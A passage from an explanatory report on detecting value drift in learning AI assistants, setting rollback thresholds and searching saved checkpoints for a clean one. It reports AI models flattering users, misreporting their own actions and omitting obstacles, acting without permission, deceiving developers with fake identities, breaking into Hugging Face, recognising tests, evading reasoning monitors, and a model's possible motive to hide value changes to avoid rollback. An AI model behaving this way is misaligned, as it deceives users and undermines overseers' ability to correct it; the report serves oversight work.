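Dividing 6.9 by 2.93 gives a delay of about 2.4 days. In practice it would be closer to three days, because the developer checks only once a day and the score usually overshoots the threshold.

Suppose the drift begins on a Monday and the first three daily tests find 7, 10 and 9 bad answers. The score rises to 1.0, then 4.9, then 7.8, and the alarm goes off on Wednesday. A daily limit would have to be set at 12 bad answers to keep false alarms to one per 1,000 days, and none of the three days reached that. The drifted assistant gives 12 or more bad answers on about 19% of days, so the daily limit would take just over five days on average to detect the drift.

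This assumes that the 180 answers are independent, but answers to different wordings of the same question probably aren't. If the answers to all six wordings always pass or fail together, the developer has only 30 independent observations a day, and the delay rises to about 14 days. For cases in between, the effective number of observations is the number of answers divided by 1 + (6 − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between answers to different wordings of the same question.

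| Correlation between wordings | Effective observations per day | Delay at one false alarm per 1,000 days | Delay at one per 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 2.4 days | 3.1 days |
| 0.2 | 90 | 4.7 days | 6.3 days |
| 1 | 30 | 14.1 days | 18.9 days |

A developer who ignores the correlation detects drift faster but gets false alarms much more often than planned. If one odd question fails in all six wordings on the same morning, it adds 5.5 to a score whose threshold is 6.9. Writing more questions would help more than rewording the old ones.

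Live conversations are harder still because each exchange depends on the ones before it. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that users adapt to earlier answers and that tools feed results back into later prompts. Xie suggests looking for a change in how scores behave given their history, which takes more modelling than the simple version of the test.

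### Where the calculation can mislead

The developer has to decide in advance what size of drift to look for. If the rate of bad answers rose only to 3%, the assistant would average 5.4 bad answers a day and the score would tend to fall, so a test designed for 5% could run for months without detecting the drift. *E-detectors* (2022) offers one remedy, developed for cases where the exact probabilities are unknown. The developer can run several detectors, each suited to a different size of drift, and average them while still controlling false alarms.

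The baseline can be wrong as well. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the models' decline began with the first turn of a conversation, so the data meant to define normal behaviour already included the decline. In one of the study's tests, the best detector caught only 6.7% of the changes when false alarms were held to 5%. For one type of detector, a threshold set on GPT-4o mini didn't work on other models. The building firm's developer should take the baseline from the March version before that version learns anything at work, and reset the baseline whenever the underlying model changes.

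Comparing each week's version only with the week before has a similar flaw, because fifty small changes can add up to a large one. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes keeping a fixed set of inputs from the original validation, measuring how far the model's output probabilities move on them at each update, and adding up the movements. A CUSUM test then determines when to escalate to a higher tier of review. Nagaraj warns that the total measures activity, not distance, so a model that changes and then changes back has a large total even though it ends where it started. Comparing the model directly with the released version avoids this problem.

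"One false alarm per 1,000 days" is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it is only an average. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) notes that such an average allows false alarms to cluster at the start. A rule that gave a false alarm on the first day half the time, and otherwise waited about 2,000 days, would satisfy it. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee for a related test. With a threshold of *A*, the chance of a false alarm within *m* checks is at most *m*/*A*. With daily checks and *A* = 1,000, this limit is 3% for the first month but 36.5% for the first year. An operator for whom a needless rollback is very disruptive may want a higher threshold.

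### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented rollback of a model's dispositions. The company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days without any statistical alarm. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably also made the model more sycophantic.

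Before launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the new version, including tests of its behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues but no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and decided to launch.

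The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm but did not change the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. That took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

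A better alarm rule wouldn't have prevented this launch, since a CUSUM test requires a stream of scores and nobody was scoring sycophancy. The A/B test scores measured whether users were pleased, and a flattering model pleases people, so running that test for longer might only have made OpenAI more confident. A developer who judges the building firm's assistant by how many suppliers stop complaining would be making the same mistake.

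OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. It committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measure or testers' impressions. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, for some updates, an opt-in trial phase.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

Seventeen months later, OpenAI stopped a model before release. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour.

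Citing the Wall Street Journal, Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. The model was less lazy than its predecessor but worse in two other respects. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it would continue without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its assigned scope and having it persist when a task gets difficult.

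In both cases, the new model had attractive improvements but a worse disposition. In 2025 OpenAI had a vague warning from people and no test for the fault, whereas in 2026 it had poor results on alignment tests and could name the faults. It also acted earlier in 2026, before any customer depended on the new model. Keeping the old version in service therefore required no technical rollback and left no harm to repair, and the drawbacks were mainly commercial.

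OpenAI's decision applied to only one model in the family. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, is a safety report for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November and covered the next Astra model and its sibling Sol. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. So OpenAI released models that were worse than their predecessor on one form of honesty, less than two months after withholding a model partly for dishonesty. The fault in 6.2 may well be milder, but outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI explained the earlier decision by citing a "bar" without saying publicly where it was.

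### Matching the response to the cost of error

How sure should a developer be before reverting? Let *p* be the probability that the drift is real, *K* the cost of keeping a system that has drifted, and *R* the cost of reverting one that hasn't. Reverting has the lower expected cost when *pK* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which is the same as

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *K*)

If keeping a drifted system would do nine times as much harm as a needless rollback, the developer should revert once the probability of drift passes 10%. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. OpenAI's choice in April 2025 about whether to launch an update can be read this way. Holding the update back would have delayed some improvements, while launching it risked encouraging people in a crisis. Because the second harm was so much worse, even a modest chance that the testers' concerns were right was a reason to wait.

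An alarm alone doesn't determine *p*, which also depends on how often drift occurs. Suppose false alarms come once per 1,000 days and real drift once per 4,000. There will be about four false alarms for every real one, so *p* is only about 20% when an alarm goes off. That would justify reverting in the nine-to-one case but not in the equal one. After an alarm, the developer has good reason to run several hundred new questions the same afternoon rather than wait for more days of evidence.

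While that happens, smaller responses can limit the damage. Xie mentions recalibration, human review, switching to a fallback, and suspending one feature. The main options differ in what is lost if the alarm is false and in what keeps running if it is true.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | What continues if the drift is real |
|---|---|---|
| Pause learning | The system stops improving for a few days | The disposition it has already acquired |
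| Change the system prompt | Answers become a little less natural or useful | The altered weights, whose effects may reappear in unusual cases |
| Limit use | People do some of the work themselves | Drift in whatever the system is still allowed to do |
| Revert | Useful learning since the checkpoint is out of service | Effects of past actions, and any drift already in the checkpoint |

Pausing learning has so little downside that the building firm's developer could do it automatically at a fairly low score, well below the threshold for reverting. It also keeps the assistant from changing while people examine the evidence. But it doesn't stop the lies the assistant already tells. To limit those, the firm could stop the assistant from writing about payments, while still letting it handle delivery dates, until the extra tests are finished. If an error can't be undone, such as a large transfer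 to the wrong account, the firm should limit use on much weaker evidence than it would need for a rollback.

OpenAI took several of these steps in 2026, although mostly in response to dangerous abilities and actions rather than drift in a learning system. In August, the company said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Without confirming that the model had them, OpenAI expanded testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

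Fortune (2026) reports that after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in. OpenAI had taken a week to learn of the break-in and could not have responded before then. The changes it made included more monitoring of agents. NPR reports that in late September the company again paused training of its most advanced models after agents had exceeded their instructions.

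### Who should hold the decision

The developer has the weights, the activations and the saved checkpoints, and can act at once. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night. An outside body that had to gather its own evidence would probably have taken much longer.

Developers lose sales and face embarrassment each time they revert a model, so they have a reason to find the evidence unconvincing. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) approves of OpenAI's decision but objects that the company was the one to make it. Jackson points to the financial reward for having the best model on the market and to OpenAI's record, including a delay of apparently several weeks before it told Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Competitors might also take advantage of a cautious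 company's delay. Jackson proposes a framework in which governments assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative welcomes the decision and calls for independent oversight, so that such decisions don't depend only on a voluntary process. Barez adds that outsiders need a way to find out how companies make these decisions.

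A release can usually wait for a reviewer, but a system already in use may do harm every hour. One way to get both fast rollback and independent review is to let an engineer on duty pause or revert the system without asking anyone, but to require the agreement of someone else, whose pay doesn't depend on the changed version, before it returns to service. Some rollbacks would then cause needless losses, but under the formula above, these losses seem acceptable when keeping a drifted system in use would do great harm.

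The arrangement works only if the developer can't quietly choose which evidence the reviewer sees. Under Nagaraj's proposal, the firm and its validator jointly hold the fixed set of test inputs. Writing down the trigger before the system starts learning also helps, because people are less likely to argue about a threshold when they don't yet know which product it will stop. The building firm should have a say too, since it bears the consequences of the false assurances and may be the first to hear about them.

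### Whether earlier values deserve preference

An alarm can show that a disposition has changed without showing that it has become worse. Sometimes that is obvious, as when an assistant starts to lie. When it isn't, the developer needs a default, and the case for reverting rests on three premises:

1. Someone examined the earlier state before release.
2. Nobody approved the change.
3. Wrongly keeping bad values costs more than temporarily losing good ones.

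If all three hold, the developer should restore the earlier state and keep using it until people have reviewed the change. This argument does not depend on the earlier values being older. If the developer had tested the June dispositions in March, and the model had then drifted to the March ones by June, the same premises would favour the June ones.

The March version's advantage of having been examined can shrink quickly, because a developer might put the June version through every test that March passed, perhaps within a day. If June passes too, the first premise is much weaker, but it still holds in part because habits that suppliers' reactions rewarded may also satisfy testers. The June version therefore needs a harder examination than the March version did.

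The earlier version may also have serious faults. When OpenAI withheld 6.1, GPT-6 Astra stayed in service. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra described it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But on the day OpenAI's decision about 6.1 became public, according to Jackson, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. For instance, it had created fake identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, though the institute's Robert Kirk noted that it also attacked targets it had described as real.

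That case also weakens the premise about approval. Nobody at OpenAI had approved those faults in GPT-6 Astra, just as the building firm's developer had not approved the lies about payments. Developers approve a version based on some tests, which can miss both old faults and new drift. But the earlier version has usually been in use longer, so its operators know more about where it fails. If its known fault is worse than the suspected drift, the developer should limit use or look for another checkpoint instead of reverting automatically.

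The argument depends mostly on the premise that keeping bad values is worse than temporarily losing good ones. A system with bad values keeps acting on them. If it is still learning, it also influences the exchanges that will train it next, so the problem can grow. Removing good values doesn't start a similar process, and the loss is temporary as long as the developer saves the June version before loading the March one.

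Still, a temporary loss can hurt someone. For example, after an attempted fraud, the assistant might learn to check every change of bank details by telephone. Nobody approved the habit, and a rollback would remove it. If a forged invoice arrives during the review, the firm may lose more money than a month of bad manners would have cost it. The premise is an estimate of how the harms usually compare, so a developer who knows the harms in a particular case should use those.

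A more basic objection is that the changed values may be better. For example, the March assistant may have told suppliers about late payments only when they asked, while the June version has begun to warn them in advance. Reverting by default would treat this improvement in honesty as a defect. But if people examine the change after reverting and decide they want it, they can deliberately train or write it into a new version, test that version and release it. The firm loses the improvement for a few weeks, then gets it back with a record of who approved it and why.

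The reply works only if the review takes place. If the developer has no time for it, the temporary default becomes a permanent freeze, and the next rollback erases everything the system learned in use about how to behave. If the reviewers check only whether the June version answers as the March version did, they will reject every improvement in values. People have to judge by their own standards whether the new conduct is better, and those standards may also have changed since March.

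Readopting a change also means separating it from whatever came with it. According to Jackson, OpenAI plans to keep using the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra for future versions while working on the faults. Barez cautions that training a model to improve on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause, and asks for evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. Likewise, if someone wants to keep a good disposition, reviewers need to see it in settings that weren't used to select it.

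The remaining objection is that a system that cares about keeping its present values, and can foresee that visible change leads to reversal, has a reason to hide the change. Reverting by default might then reduce reports of drift without reducing drift itself. This objection applies only to a system that has aims about its own future and understands its situation well enough to act on them, and the building firm's assistant probably is not one. The objection is harder to dismiss for more capable models. Mowshowitz lists findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both abilities would help a model protect its values from a rollback, though neither finding shows a model doing so.

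Any effective correction, including retraining and shutdown, creates this incentive to hide changes in values, so abandoning rollback wouldn't remove it. A credible promise to review changes fairly might reduce it for a system whose new values would pass. The promise does little for a system that expects its values to fail, and those are the values operators most need to find. An operator can weaken the incentive by restoring the tested version on a fixed schedule, whatever the tests show, because hiding a change then wouldn't prevent the next reset. However, the operator would have to give up or retrain anything useful the system had learned since the last reset.

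## Choosing which saved state to return to

After an alarm, the developer has to pick a checkpoint to restore. OpenAI's choice in April 2025 was simple, because GPT-4o's flattery came with a single update and the previous version was still available. The building firm's assistant keeps changing, and nobody knows when it began to misreport payments. The developer has to go back far enough to restore an assistant that hasn't drifted, but going back further than that loses learning the firm could have kept.

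### Why the newest checkpoint may be contaminated

A checkpoint is contaminated if the developer saved it after drift began but before anyone noticed. It loads normally, but restoring it also restores the drift. Suppose the developer updates and saves the assistant every day and takes 14 days to detect a drift. The 14 newest checkpoints are all contaminated, so the usual practice of restoring the latest one would not remove the drift.

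Supercomputer operators also face this problem. A long simulation saves its state regularly, so that a crash loses hours of work instead of weeks. A crash is obvious, but a stray particle can flip a bit in memory without stopping the program, which then continues with a wrong number. Engineers call this a silent error, and it may show only much later, when the program uses the corrupted data. In *When is multi-version checkpointing needed?*, Lu, Zheng and Chien (2013) modelled future machines with such errors and found that one checkpoint was too few, and that acceptable protection could take from two to more than a dozen.

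### How often to save and how many to keep

Saving takes time, but saving rarely means losing more work after an error. In 1974 J. W. Young published the interval that balances these two costs, and Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, give a short derivation. Let *C* be the time one save takes, *μ* the average time between errors and *T* the interval between saves. Saving uses up about *C*/*T* of the available time. An error strikes halfway through an interval on average and so destroys *T*/2 of work, which is a share of *T*/2*μ*. The total, *C*/*T* + *T*/2*μ*, is smallest when the two shares are equal:

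*T* = √(2*Cμ*)

If saving the assistant interrupts its learning for ten minutes, and real drift occurs once every 4,000 days, the best interval between saves is about a week.

Detection latency doesn't appear in the formula for the best checkpoint interval. An operator loses all the work done between an error and its detection, however closely spaced the checkpoints are, so latency makes every interval worse by the same amount and doesn't change which one is best. Lu, Zheng and Chien had added the average latency to *μ*, but Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* that this was a mistake. For general distributions, their result holds only to first order, when the latency is short compared with the time between errors. The proof also assumes that the operator keeps every checkpoint and can tell which was the last good one.

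Latency does determine how many checkpoints to keep. Suppose the developer keeps the latest *k*, spaced *T* apart, and the average latency is *L*. Aupy and colleagues show that, once a drift has occurred, the chance that no clean checkpoint is left is at most

exp(−(*k* − 1)*T* / *L*)

The formula has *k* − 1 instead of *k* because drift can begin almost a full interval after the last clean save. The formula assumes that latency follows an exponential distribution, so an undetected drift is equally likely to be detected on any given day, however long it has lasted.

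With daily checkpoints, *T* is 1. If *L* is the 14-day delay from the earlier example in which all six wordings of a question pass or fail together, a 1% risk requires (*k* − 1)/14 to be at least ln 100, or about 4.6. So *k* − 1 must be at least 64.5, and the developer needs 66 checkpoints. The 1% risk applies to each drift, and over ten drifts the risk would be nearly 10%.

The period the checkpoints cover matters more than their number, since eleven weekly ones would meet the same target. If the number of slots is fixed, saving more often can increase the risk of losing every clean checkpoint. Aupy and colleagues consider a ten-day computation with room for three checkpoints. At the best interval of about 100 minutes, that risk is about 1 in 2,600. If each checkpoint takes a tenth as long to save, Young's formula shortens the interval to less than 35 minutes, and the risk rises to about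 one half because the three checkpoints cover too little time.

The assumption that detection delays are exponential is doubtful for a drifting model. With a CUSUM test, the delay is fairly predictable for drift of the expected size, so 66 checkpoints may be more than the developer needs. For smaller drift they may be too few, so the developer should keep the March version permanently, outside any rotation. If every clean checkpoint in the rotation were lost, the developer could still return to that tested release, whereas a simulation would have to start over.

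### Spacing checkpoints by age

The developer could cover the same period with far fewer files by keeping recent checkpoints close together and older ones further apart. Eight checkpoints, aged 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 days, would be enough. But if drift began 33 days ago, the 32-day-old checkpoint is contaminated, so the developer must return to the 64-day-old one and lose a month of sound learning.

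| Scheme | Checkpoints | Oldest | Chance that none is clean | Sound learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 66 | 65 days | 1.0% | Up to 1 day |
| Weekly | 11 | 70 days | 0.7% | Up to 7 days |
| Ages doubling | 8 | 128 days | 0.01% | Up to as many days as the drift lasted |

No schedule can keep checkpoints at those eight ages, because every checkpoint gets a day older each day, but a common rotation comes close. The developer overwrites one slot every second day, another every fourth day, another every eighth, and so on, up to two slots that take turns every 64 days. On day 200, the eight checkpoints would be 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 24, 40 and 72 days old. If drift had begun nine days earlier, the developer would have to go back 24 days, nearly three times as far as necessary. The oldest checkpoint would vary between 64 and 127 days old, and when it is only 64 days old, the risk is again about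 1%. Aupy and colleagues' bound doesn't directly cover this rotation, because they don't analyze schemes that keep some older checkpoints, which they leave to future research.

Whether eight files are preferable to 66 depends partly on storage costs, and partly on how much the assistant learns in a month.

### Testing a state before saving it

If the developer had a perfect test for value drift, one checkpoint would be enough. The developer would test the model just before each save. If the model passed, the new checkpoint would be clean and could replace the old one. If it failed, the developer would restore the old checkpoint, knowing that the drift began after that save.

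Bautista-Gomez and colleagues give the best interval for this arrangement as √(*μ*(*V* + *C*)), where *V* is the time the test takes. The factor of 2 disappears because the error is detected only at the end of the interval, so the operator loses the whole interval instead of half. If testing and saving the assistant take two hours together, the formula gives about 18 days. The firm should test much more often than that, because the formula counts only lost work. A drifted assistant could mislead suppliers for the full 18 days, whereas a wrong number inside a simulation usually harms nobody before the next test.

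When saving takes much less time than testing, the developer can save several times between tests. After a failure, the developer has to test the unverified checkpoints too. In one of Aupy and colleagues' examples, where a save takes 6 seconds and a test takes 100 seconds, the best schedule has one test for every three saves.

Perfect tests hardly exist, even for supercomputers. Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, call them "more a perspective than an actual proposal". They study tests that miss recent errors but catch them once the damage has grown, which is closer to the case of drift. If every error becomes detectable within a known time, two checkpoints are enough, because passing the current test shows that the previous checkpoint was clean.

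Suppose any drift in the assistant becomes detectable within 14 days of starting, so the developer tests the assistant and saves a checkpoint every 14 days. If today's test finds no drift, the checkpoint from two weeks ago is safe, because any drift in it would be detectable by now. Today's checkpoint can't be confirmed safe until the next test. If today's test finds drift, the developer returns to the checkpoint from four weeks ago, because the one from two weeks ago might contain drift that was too small to detect at the time.

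The guarantee depends on the fifteen-day limit, and nobody can promise such a limit for values. A test may miss drift that stays small or appears only in conversations the test doesn't include. Kaplan cites a report that harmful examples leave no visible trace in a model's answers if they make up less than 7.5% of its training data. Kaplan's own Qwen model, after training on 75% harmful advice, would have passed a test with reasoning switched on, and the developer would have labelled it clean. A test may also produce no verdict. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

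Repeating an imperfect test helps if the test misses drift by chance, but not if its questions don't cover the value that drifted. So a label such as "verified" on a checkpoint is too vague to be much use later. The developer should record which questions the version answered, with what settings, and how small a shift the test could have detected. Keeping old checkpoints also lets the developer run new tests on them. For example, a sycophancy test added in May can still be run on versions saved in March.

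### Searching the saved states by bisection

Testing all 66 checkpoints thoroughly takes a lot of time and computing power, so the developer might use bisection, a method programmers use to find the change that broke a program. The developer starts with an old checkpoint known to be good and a new one known to be bad, and tests the one in the middle. If it is good, the fault began later, and if it is bad, the fault began at that checkpoint or earlier. Each test halves the range, so seven tests are enough to find the last good checkpoint among 66 daily ones.

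The middle of the saved history is often a poor place to start the search. In *BISCEPTER*, Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026) traced 8,172 bugs in three large software projects and found that half came from the newest 0.69% of the project's history. Moving the search towards versions where bugs had usually begun reduced the number of steps by about 26% on average. The assistant's developer can likewise search where drift is most likely to have begun. With an exponential latency averaging 14 days, half of all drifts began within the past ten days, and only about 10% began more than 33 days ago. The developer should therefore first test the ten-day-old checkpoint, or one near the starting date estimated from the CUSUM score.

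Noise is a bigger difficulty. For the assistant whose rate of bad answers rises from 2% to 5%, the developer might give each checkpoint 180 independent probes and call it bad after six or more bad answers. This would misjudge a clean checkpoint 15% of the time and a drifted one 11% of the time, so the chance of getting all seven tests in the search right is only about 40%. With 720 probes per checkpoint (5,040 in total) and a threshold of 24 bad answers, each error rate falls to about 1.2%, and the search succeeds about 92% of the time.

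*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) shows that the number of probes needed rises with log *n*/*ε*², where *n* is the number of checkpoints and *ε* is how precisely the search must separate good from bad. Doubling the number of checkpoints therefore adds few probes, but halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number needed.

Google has a method that makes better use of unreliable tests. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that assigns each version a probability of having introduced the fault and updates these probabilities after every test. The program also assigns a probability to there being no fault, which is useful because about 40% of the 13,600 test failures in the study were false alarms. Its main advantage over ordinary bisection was in recognising these false alarms,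 but it was also slightly better at finding real faults, succeeding 97.5% of the time compared with 96.1%.

A drift search should allow for that answer too, since false alarms may outnumber real ones. But Henderson and colleagues assume that a faulty program never passes its test, so a single pass rules out a fault in that version and every earlier one. A drifted model can easily pass by luck, as the 11% above shows. The developer would have to change the calculation so that a pass lowers the estimated probability of drift without ruling it out.

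Accepting a contaminated checkpoint is usually a worse mistake than rejecting a clean one, so the developer should retest the checkpoint the search selects with many new questions before restoring it. If there is still doubt, the developer should choose an older one.

### How far back a clean checkpoint may lie

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) searched this way in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, using models they had deliberately damaged. They fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code for about 40 training steps, saving checkpoints along the way. They then looked for the latest checkpoint with no statistically detectable increase in misalignment over a model trained on secure code for the same time.

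Seven training runs ended in misalignment. By the last safe checkpoint, the models had acquired on average 93% of the skill the training was meant to teach. Going back far enough to remove the misalignment therefore lost little of the skill on average, though two of the models kept only 75% and 87%. These figures come from short training on one narrow task. An assistant that learns unrelated facts every week would lose every fact it learned after the checkpoint.

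The position of the safe checkpoint varied widely. It was at step 8 in both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, but at step 24 in one run of Qwen3-235B and step 12 in another that differed only in its random seed. A fixed rule such as "go back two weeks" would work in some runs and fail in others, so the checkpoints from each run need to be tested.

A checkpoint could pass the test and still be unsound. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, designed to provoke bad behaviour, the apparently safe Qwen checkpoint behaved much like the fully trained model, but the DeepSeek checkpoint did about as well as its counterpart trained on secure code. The Qwen result suggests that a disposition can be present in a checkpoint before ordinary questions reveal it.

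### Drift that is gradual or comes and goes

Bisection assumes that every version before a single change is good and every version after it is bad. *Time Travel* (2025), a paper on using language models with bisection, warns that behavioural tests can give inconsistent results around that change, in which case bisection is no longer guaranteed to find it. Bisection could fail for values even with a perfect test, because values may not change at a single moment.

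Suppose the assistant's rate of bad answers rises steadily from 2% to 5% over a month. With a cut-off of 3.5%, bisection will return a checkpoint just below it, at perhaps 3.4%. It finds where the rate crosses a chosen limit, which is the mathematical problem Gretta and Price solve, rather than where the drift began. The restored assistant would still give bad answers 70% more often than the March version. By choosing the cut-off, the firm decides how much unapproved change it will accept. A stricter cut-off would bring the assistant closer to the March version, but the developer would need many more probes to tell neighbouring checkpoints apart.

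Drift that disappears and returns can mislead the search. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a Qwen model alternately on risky and prudent financial advice. The risky advice sharply increased its misaligned answers. In the first runs, about 40 prudent examples brought the rate back down, and the model then seemed to resist further risky advice. Much of this depended on the prudent answers being longer. With the lengths matched, the quick recovery largely disappeared, and further risky advice could misalign the model again.

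An assistant that keeps learning might also alternate between good and bad behavior, depending on what its users send it. If it misreported payments between 40 and 30 days ago, then behaved well, then relapsed 12 days ago, the result of the search could depend on which checkpoint the developer tests first. A developer who starts with the 33-day-old checkpoint would find it bad, search further back and end just before the first episode. One who starts with the 10-day-old checkpoint would also find it bad, but might then try the 20-day-old one, which passes, and end just before the relapse. Both would have followed the procedure correctly without learning that there were two episodes.

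Programmers face the same difficulty. Bendík, Beneš and Černá (2017), in *Finding Regressions in Projects under Version Control Systems*, point out that programmers may introduce a bug, remove it by accident and later bring it back. Their search method favours the latest reappearance, which suits a programmer who wants to repair the current version. Someone restoring a model has more reason to go back before the first episode, because the model may have kept the disposition while behaving well between episodes.

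Internal readings may not show when drift began. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to an abrupt turn in the direction of an adapter's weights. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn during the first round of risky advice but not in later rounds, so it couldn't show when each episode began. It is safer to test checkpoints across the whole period. If there are only eight, testing them all with 720 probes each takes 5,760 probes, hardly more than bisecting 66 checkpoints, which is another reason to space checkpoints by age.

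### Where the comparison with supercomputers breaks down

A developer can confirm that the March checkpoint is exactly the file it saved by using a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if any bit does. No similar calculation can establish that the model in the file is honest. The only evidence of honesty comes from sampling the model's answers or measuring its internals, and both methods have a margin of error.

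Supercomputer operators can also check any program by running the same calculation twice and comparing the results. Benoit and colleagues explain that two random errors almost never produce the same wrong result, so matching results can be taken as correct. Training the assistant twice on the same emails would not show that it was free of drift, because the drift comes from the suppliers' reactions and both copies would learn the same lie. For the same reason, a simulation can safely repeat the work lost in a rollback, but replaying the assistant's lost training data could bring the drift back.

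Drift can also pass from one model to the next before anyone finds its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this happened with the verbal habit mentioned earlier. The company first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. It thought the habit might have started earlier, and the numbers didn't look alarming at the time. OpenAI didn't trace the habit to the "nerdy" style until after GPT-5.4. That style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins.

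By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Its training data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and the new model had the habit too. Dishonesty could spread in the same way if a company reused a drifted model's answers as training data. Even if a checkpoint is free of the fault, the data saved with it for retraining might not be.

Finally, there may be no clean checkpoint to find. Bisection needs a version known to be good. The first release is the natural choice, but it passed only the tests that existed at the time. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025, for example, had presumably never been tested for sycophancy. Before searching the checkpoints between March and June, the building firm's developer should give the March version the same questions about payments that exposed the June one. If the March version also lies, the fault was there from the start,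 and the developer has to correct it by further training.

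## What a model forgets when its weights are restored, and how it can relearn

Suppose the search ends at a checkpoint from 1 May. Loading it removes everything the building firm's assistant has learned since then, such as a supplier's move to Leeds and how to fill in a delivery form that came in two weeks later. If staff taught it in mid-May to stop adding VAT twice, the mistake comes back. Safety fixes disappear too, which is easy to overlook because people revert a model to make it safer. If the developer found in late May that a forged email could get the assistant to change a supplier's bank details, and trained it to refuse, the restored version will probably accept the forgery again.

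When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, users likewise lost the fresher data and better use of memory that had come with it.

### Measuring the loss

An early measure comes from recommendation systems, the models that choose which videos or advertisements to show. Maeng, Bharuka and colleagues (2020), in *CPR*, studied how Facebook trains them. Most of such a model consists of large tables spread over many machines. When one machine fails, the operator can restore that machine's part from the last checkpoint and let the others carry on. The restored part has then lost everything it learned since the checkpoint. Maeng and colleagues define the "portion of lost samples", to which each failure adds

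(*s* − *c*) / (*t* × *N*)

where *s* is the number of training examples processed so far, *c* the number at the last checkpoint, *t* the number in the whole run and *N* the number of machines that share the tables. In a full rollback every part goes back, so *N* is 1. If the assistant has learned from 12,000 exchanges since March, and 4,000 of them came after 1 May, it loses a third.

In simulations with up to 32 failures, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to this number, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.82 on two sets of advertising data. The measure is easy to compute because it requires only a count. But it treats all examples alike, and the assistant may have learned more that matters from one forged email than from a thousand routine orders.

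The developer therefore also needs dated tests, with questions about events in the discarded period. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of this kind called Daily Oracle, which generates questions from each day's news. They further trained six small open models on web pages from after the models' original data ended. For each set of questions, they report acquisition, the share that a model got wrong before the extra training and right afterwards, and forgetting, the share that went from right to wrong.

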